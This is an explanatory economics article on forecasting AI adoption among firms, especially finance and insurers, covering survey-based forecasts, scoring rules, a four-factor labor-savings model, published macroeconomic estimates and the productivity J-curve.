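Forecasters can also ask firms about their plans. In 2024, 75% of British firms used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, which implied 85% by 2027. In the 2022 survey, 58% used machine learning and 14% planned to, which implied 72% by 2025 if those plans also covered three years. The table also includes American plans and two older cases.

| What the forecast covered | Forecast for | Forecast | Recorded |
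|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial firms using AI | 2025 | 72% | 75% (2024) |
| UK financial firms using AI | 2027 | 85% | 86% (2026) |
| US firms using AI | Mid-2025 | 9% | About 9% |
| US firms using AI | Mid-2026 | 21% | 21.7% |
| US firms using AI | Autumn 2026 | 22% | 24.6% |
| Companies with generative AI in production | Late 2024 | 47% | 60% |
| Loans through the mortgage buyers' own systems | 1999 | 80% to 85% | 39% and 50% |

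British firms reached both of their planned levels of adoption at least a year early. Both times, their plans implied that adoption would grow by about 0.21 logits a year, but it grew by 0.39 and 0.36. One likely reason is that adding up plans assumes no firm without a plan will adopt. The mortgage buyers, who were forecasting the use of their own product, made the only large overestimate in the table.

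The American figures come from the Census survey, which asks whether a business expects to use AI within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of businesses expected to at the start of 2025, and that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. At the end of the year, about 18% used AI and 21% expected to, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Kent Applied lists use at 21.7% six months later.

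Whether firms' forecast of AI use was too high or too low depends on the date it was for. Slides published by the National Academies, dated to April 2026, put use at about 18% and gave firms' forecast for the fall as about 22%. Comparing that forecast with the 19.8% recorded in the survey that closed on May 3 would be misleading, because that survey came months before the forecast was due. By early October the rate was 24.6%, which would make the forecast two or three points too low. But the slides' 18% matches answers collected between November and January better than April's, so the forecast may have been for May to July, when use averaged about 21%. In that case, it was about a point too high.

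*AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels 2026), by two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' expected AI adoption with actual adoption for the whole period since 2023. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and lately close to expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, for example, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The results are consistent with firms learning to judge where AI is useful, but the economists want a longer series before confirming this.

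The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Research Spotlight* found that the average miss was within two percentage points, though accuracy varied greatly by industry. A two-point miss is large compared with the trend until August 2024, when the share of firms using AI was rising by only about 1.2 points a year. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.6 points over six months. Firms' plans were more useful when the trend changed. The Economic Innovation Group noted that expected use began to climb in August 2024 while current use stayed on its old path, and that current use sped up about six months later.

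In early May 2026, 39% of finance and insurance firms expected to use AI within six months. That forecast still has to be checked against the Census Bureau's rate for the sector in early November. The projected rate is about 41% if finance kept pace with all firms on the logit scale after May, but the recorded rate could easily differ. The Economic Innovation Group estimates that the standard errors on sector rates are about one to three points. With a standard error of two points on each figure, a recorded rate from 34% to 44% would be consistent with firms having forecast correctly. The November question also uses the "Super Intelligence" wording. In an earlier round, finance firms' expectations in late 2025 underestimated the growth they reported by the second quarter of 2026.

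### How to score a forecast

A plan such as "85% by 2027" can be judged only by how far off it was, but scoring rules can also measure whether a forecast with probabilities was overconfident or too cautious.

Interval coverage applies to ranges. Over many forecasts, 80% ranges should contain the result about 80% of the time. Small numbers say little: among 20 independent ranges, anything from 13 to 19 hits would be unremarkable. Coverage alone also rewards useless ranges, because 0% to 100% is never wrong. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty to the width:

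score for an 80% range = width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside

A lower score is better. The British range of 88% to 98% scores 10 if the result falls inside it and 40 if the 2030 survey reports 85%. The American range of 12% to 65% scores 53 even if the result falls inside it, because too little is known to narrow the range.

The Brier score applies to events that either happen or don't. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that more than half of American car insurers will qualify in 2030. If that happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.04. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by giving that answer every time.

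The Census survey could supply thousands of Brier scores. Each business answers every twelve weeks, so two rounds after saying whether it expects to use AI, it reports whether it does. Treating an expected "yes" as a 100% forecast and "no" as 0% would show which kinds of firm forecast well. Sector averages don't show this because opposite errors cancel out.

### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts of AI adoption state a population, a date and a probability. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), the most detailed recent one, estimates how exposed 236 occupations in five American technology regions are to AI agents. It models adoption in each region as a logistic curve with its own speed, midpoint and ceiling. Gupta and Kumar set these values using patents, venture capital, job postings and business surveys, and did not fit them to adoption dates.

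| Region | Speed | Midpoint | Ceiling | Start of 2026 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | Spring 2024 | 92% | 75% | 91% |
| Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.62 | Start of 2025 | 85% | 55% | 81% |
| New York | 0.48 | Autumn 2025 | 78% | 41% | 69% |

The last two columns are calculated from the parameters. They can't be scored, because it isn't clear what they are shares of. The speeds draw on surveys of companies, while the ceilings are meant to reflect the proportion of occupations that agents could handle. The evidence also constrains the speed very loosely. Gupta and Kumar's bounds run from 0.25, at which adoption takes 18 years to climb from 10% to 90%, to about 2.1, at which it takes two.

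The choice of curve affects their conclusions. They multiply an occupation's exposure score by the region's adoption rate, and the threshold for moderate risk is 0.35. On the San Francisco curve, credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists reach 0.43 to 0.47 by 2030. On the New York curve, the same occupations with the same tasks would reach 0.32 to 0.36, a range that spans the threshold.

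Expert panels avoid the problem of undefined shares. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI specialists and experienced forecasters. They answer dated questions with probabilities, so their forecasts can be scored later. The panel's adoption question closest to these targets is about the share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI, so it can't be used to check a forecast of the share of firms using AI.

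Several British forecasts can be checked sooner. In 2024 firms expected their median number of AI uses to rise from 9 to 21 within three years, which the regulators could check in 2027. Plans in the 2026 survey imply that 94% of the firms that completed it will have agents by mid-2027. Based on how earlier plans turned out, a forecaster might expect firms to meet these on time, but agents are new enough that a firm that reported a "deployed" agent in 2026 could drop it within a year.

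## From firms using AI to economic penetration

The British forecast of 94% for 2030 counts a bank that uses one chatbot the same as a bank that runs its whole back office on AI. Economic penetration, the share of an industry's work or output that AI affects, can stay low long after most firms have adopted it.

American finance already shows the gap. In late 2025, 63% of workers in finance and insurance used generative AI for their jobs. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, estimate that they were using it in only 9.7% of the sector's working hours in spring 2026. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, puts the hours saved at 3.3%. Workers report how long they use AI and how much longer the same work would have taken without it, so both figures are approximate. They are lower still across all industries,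 where 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the past week and it saved 2.2% of hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

A forecaster can get from adoption to savings by multiplying four factors:

saving in labor costs = F × W × R × C

- F is the output-weighted share of firms, meaning the share of the industry's output that comes from firms using AI. Surveys seldom weight by output, so the employment-weighted share usually stands in for it.
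- W is the share of work affected, meaning the part of an adopting firm's work that AI could do or speed up. Economists call this exposure. It describes what the technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it.
- R is the share of that exposed work in which the firm relies on AI in production. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists checking, quality control, liability and the cost of integration as reasons why firms keep AI out of work it could do.
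- C is the cost saved on the work where the firm relies on AI, after paying for the software and for people to check it.

Economic penetration is the product of the first three factors, and C converts it into a saving. Regulation of decisions mainly affects R. An insurer that must keep a person in charge of every claim refusal can still count as an adopter, but it relies on AI for less of its work.

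### What the Census Bureau found inside firms

The best U.S. evidence on F and R comes from questions that the Census Bureau added to its business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, and the Bureau's economists analyzed their answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in at least one business function | 18% (32% weighted by employment) | All firms |
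| Expected to use it within six months | 22% | All firms |
| Had workers who used AI in their tasks | 23% (41% weighted by employment) | All firms |
| Used AI in three or fewer functions | 57% | Firms using AI |
| Used it in sales and marketing | 52% | Firms using AI |
| Used it in strategy and business development | 45% | Firms using AI |
| Used it in IT | 41% | Firms using AI |
| Used it only to assist workers | 66% | Firms using AI |
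| Limited workers' use to three or fewer kinds of task | 65% | Firms whose workers used generative AI |
| Reported AI-related job cuts | 2% | Firms |

Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey asked about. Workers used generative AI mainly for writing and editing (85%), looking up information (50%) and analyzing documents (47%), according to the economists' poster on the same paper.

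More firms in the survey reported that their workers used AI than reported using it as a business. Some workers start using AI before their employer formally adopts it, though firms also adopt some systems that their workers never handle directly. TechInformed points out that the person who answered for the firm also answered for its workers, so the survey could miss AI use that staff don't disclose.

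In finance, information and professional services, 50% to 60% of very large firms used AI, or 60% to 70% when weighted by employment. The economists don't give a separate range for finance. The 52 in the poster's "Finance (52)" label is the sector's code in the official industry classification, not its adoption rate. Very large firms produce most of the output in banking and insurance, so a forecaster should set F nearer to their employment-weighted 60% to 70% than to the 34% of all finance and insurance firms that used AI in May 2026.

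Few firms have handed much work over to AI. Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau reports in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (2026) that about one in four firms used AI to replace tasks that workers did. If that means one in four of the firms using AI, and 71% of those replaced only a small number of tasks, then about 7% of AI users, or 1.3% of all firms, had replaced more than a few.

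The economists also found that firms were more likely to report employment decreases if they used AI in more functions or had invested in training, new workflows and technology to support it. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between workers' use of AI for their own tasks and job cuts. Giving staff a chatbot therefore seems to change employment much less than reorganizing around AI does. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but successful firms have more money to spend on AI, and Jarmin cautions that surveys like this one can't easily show what AI caused.

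Other measures of job losses from AI are small too. About 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment over the past three years, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), which summarizes the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Carrier Management (2026) reported almost 102,000 announced American job cuts attributed to AI in about the first half of the year, less than 0.1% of the country's jobs. Finance may see more losses, since office and administrative staff make up about a quarter of employment in financial activities.

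### An example for insurance

Suppose insurers using AI write 60% of premiums, the low end of the Census range, to allow for smaller companies. W depends on what the staff do. The table combines an invented split of the payroll with exposure figures from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania forecasting group.

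| Staff | Share of payroll (assumed) | Share of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative, such as claims clerks | 30% | 75.5% |
| Business and financial, such as adjusters and underwriters | 30% | 68.4% |
| Sales | 20% | 60.1% |
| Computer | 10% | 62.6% |
| Management | 10% | 49.9% |

The weighted average is 66%. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), a study by OECD economists, gives a range of 50% to 80% for knowledge-intensive services such as finance. Exposure also varies within finance. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites research showing that jobs based on personal dealings are less exposed than those based on rule-based analysis.

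For C, Arnon reviewed seven studies of generative AI at work and took an average saving of about 25%. The survey of finance workers gives the same figure. If AI was in use for 9.7 hours in every 100 and saved 3.3 hours, the work would have taken 13.0 hours without it, a saving of 25%. No survey measures R directly, so the example sets it at 25%, which keeps the result close to what finance workers report.

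0.60 × 0.66 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.5% of labor costs

In this example, 60% of the industry has adopted AI, but the first three factors give an economic penetration of 9.9%, meaning that about a tenth of the industry's work has changed.

Leaving out F, an adopting insurer saves 4.1%. This is close to the 4% rise in labor productivity that Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found at European firms that adopted AI. The match is encouraging but loose, because their sample covers many industries and the gains were concentrated in medium and large firms.

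Doubling any factor doubles the saving, so the factor with the most room to change matters most. The next table varies one factor at a time and holds the others at their starting values. The ranges for W and C come from Filippucci and colleagues and from Arnon's studies, and the other two ranges are assumptions.

| Factor | Low | High | Saving in labor costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, share of output from firms using AI | 50% | 100% | 2.1% to 4.1% |
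| W, share of work affected | 50% | 80% | 1.9% to 3.0% |
| R, share of that work where firms rely on AI | 5% | 75% | 0.5% to 7.4% |
| C, cost saved | 10% | 55% | 1.0% to 5.4% |

R matters most, and a count of adopters contains almost no information about it. The saving would rise by two-thirds if every remaining insurer adopted AI, but it would quadruple if the current adopters relied on AI for all exposed work. The British forecast has adoption rising from 86% to 94% of firms, which would add only about a tenth to the saving even if the new adopters were as large as the old ones.

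The 7.4% is probably too high, because the factors are not independent. Firms tend to start with the work where AI saves most, so C should fall as R rises. The saving measured in experiments may also be higher than a typical firm can expect, partly because researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well (Imas, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

Labor is also a small part of an insurer's costs. If pay came to 12% of premiums, a 2.5% saving on pay would be worth 0.3% of premiums, or $3 on a $1,000 policy. Claims might take 70% of premiums, so a fraud model that cut claims costs by 1% would save $7 on the same policy, with hardly any effect on working hours. The four factors leave out savings on claims, so a forecast for insurance needs a separate line for them.

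### What published estimates assume about adoption

Economists who estimate AI's effect on the whole economy use versions of the same calculation. Their results range from less than 1% to about 20% over a decade. The lowest and highest estimates use the same W but very different values for R, which reflects adoption, and for C.

Most of them start from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu took about 20% of the economy's work as exposed and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. With average savings of about 14% on that work, the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) was about 0.7% over the decade. Acemoglu used the 23% in place of both R and the speed of adoption, without fitting an adoption curve. That figure comes from a study of computer vision,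 which costs more to adapt to each business than a language model does.

Arnon kept the 23% but estimated that 40% of the economy was exposed. Both economists used the same ratings of what AI can do, but Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do more than 90%, while Arnon also included those of which it could do 50% to 90%. Arnon then added an adoption path based on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, each of which 40% to 50% of workers were using by the end of its first decade.

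OECD economists assumed faster change. *Miracle or myth* (2024) estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the United States. In a 2025 study, Filippucci and colleagues projected the share of firms using AI intensively in core functions along three paths, modeled on the spread of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium), and mobile phones (fast).

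*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has the largest estimate. It takes Acemoglu's exposure and labor share but leaves out the 23%, so firms use AI in all exposed work. It also assumes that AI raises productivity in those tasks by an average of 175%:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

Two changes lower this result substantially. Acemoglu's formula uses the percentage of cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive finishes a task in 36% of the original time, which saves 64%. Using 64% gives a result of 7.2%, and multiplying by the omitted 23% lowers it to 1.7%.

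| Estimate | Assumed adoption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% of exposed work within ten years | About 0.7% over ten years |
| Arnon | 23% of exposed work eventually, at the pace of computers, the internet and the cloud | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 30% to about 60% of American firms by 2034 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in labor productivity |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | All exposed work | About 20% over ten years |

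In the 2026 data, the number of AI users is ahead of most of these assumptions. The earlier technologies Arnon considers took ten years to reach 40% to 50% of workers, while generative AI reached 39% in three and a half. The old Census question, on AI use in producing goods or services, is the closest American measure to what the OECD's economists counted. If adoption on that measure continued at its speed in the year to September 2025, it would pass 60% in about mid-2030, about four years before the fastest OECD path does.

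Some assumptions about how deeply firms use AI look too generous. Filippucci and colleagues assume that every firm they count as an adopter uses AI in all its exposed tasks, which in effect sets R at 100%. They count only intensive users to make this more plausible, but most firms in the Census survey used AI in three functions or fewer. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, which draws on a survey of executives at American firms, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow".

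Arnon's estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth in 2025, 0.01 percentage points, is much smaller than the time savings workers report would suggest. Over that year, the share of all American working hours that AI saved rose from 1.4% to 2.0%, according to Bick and colleagues. If workers had turned all the extra time into output, and labor's share of income were 57%, AI would have contributed about 0.3 points. By the same arithmetic, the 2.2% of hours saved by spring 2026 would mean a productivity gain of 1.2%, most of the gain that Arnon expects by 2035.

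The evidence so far suggests that most of the saved time has not become output, rather than that Arnon's estimate is much too low. Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative records showing that chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. A claims handler who finishes a letter ten minutes early may answer email more slowly or check the file more carefully, and neither appears in the insurer's output.

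Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years. That is a little under 0.5 points a year, near the low end of the OECD's range for the United States.

All the estimates focus on doing existing work more cheaply. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper excludes the most important ways AI could affect the economy, and Arnon acknowledges leaving out new products and faster innovation. The omission matters because the executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed attributed their gains mainly to innovation and higher demand. New bank and insurance products also have to pass through regulators, so these gains may come later than back-office savings.

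### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines are an example of how long an effect can take to appear after adoption. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), James Bessen found that the average number of tellers in an urban American bank branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Much of the reduction therefore came 20 to 35 years after the first machines appeared in the late 1960s.

Each branch employed 35% fewer tellers, but the total number of tellers fell by only about 7%, so a count of teller jobs would have missed most of the change. Cheaper branches were worth opening in more places, and the number of urban branches rose by 43% over the same period. Looser limits on where banks could open branches probably contributed to this expansion, along with the machines.

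A forecaster in 1985 who correctly predicted that most banks would install cash machines could still have been badly wrong about how many tellers banks would employ in 1990. For AI, the equivalent of measuring tellers per branch would be measuring staff hours per claim or per loan, which few firms publish. An insurer that halves the hours per claim might use the saved hours to handle more claims or investigate more fraud, in which case its headcount would hardly change.

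### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing costs money before it pays off, so a firm's measured productivity can fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. The economist Michael Spence expects AI to follow it across the economy, with huge investment at the start.

Suppose an insurer moves its claims department onto AI. Staff spend time cleaning data, testing the system and learning new procedures, and AI saves more time as they finish this work. The figures are invented and are shares of the department's hours.

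| Year | Spent on reorganizing | Saved by AI | Net for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | −3% | −3% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | −2% | −5% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | +2% | −3% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | +6% | +3% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | +7% | +10% |

Someone measuring the department in year 2 would conclude that AI had made it less productive. The insurer doesn't recover its costs until the middle of year 4. Official statistics make the dip look worse because they count the hours spent on reorganizing as a cost but don't count the cleaned data and new procedures as output. Later, they overstate AI's effect by attributing to it gains that came partly from that earlier work.

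The curve also affects industry averages. If half of all insurers were in year 1 and half in year 4, the industry's gain would be 1.5%, even though the insurers in year 4 had gained 6%. A rush of adoption could therefore lower an industry's measured productivity for a year or two.

The direct evidence comes from American factories, where *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a J-curve. Jarmin cites this paper but describes the evidence on AI and productivity in general as "sparse and niche". Factories are an imperfect guide to insurers, which have no production lines to rebuild but have old policy systems and must satisfy supervisors.

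People can cite the J-curve to explain any disappointing result from AI, so it needs a test. If it applies, firms that reorganized around AI in 2023 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that started in 2025. If they are still not ahead after several years, a low R or C is the better explanation. The Census Bureau's questions on training, workflow changes and new technology could date the start of each firm's reorganization, if the Bureau keeps asking them. A forecaster would then count the years to a measurable effect from that date, which may be long after the firm first reported using AI.
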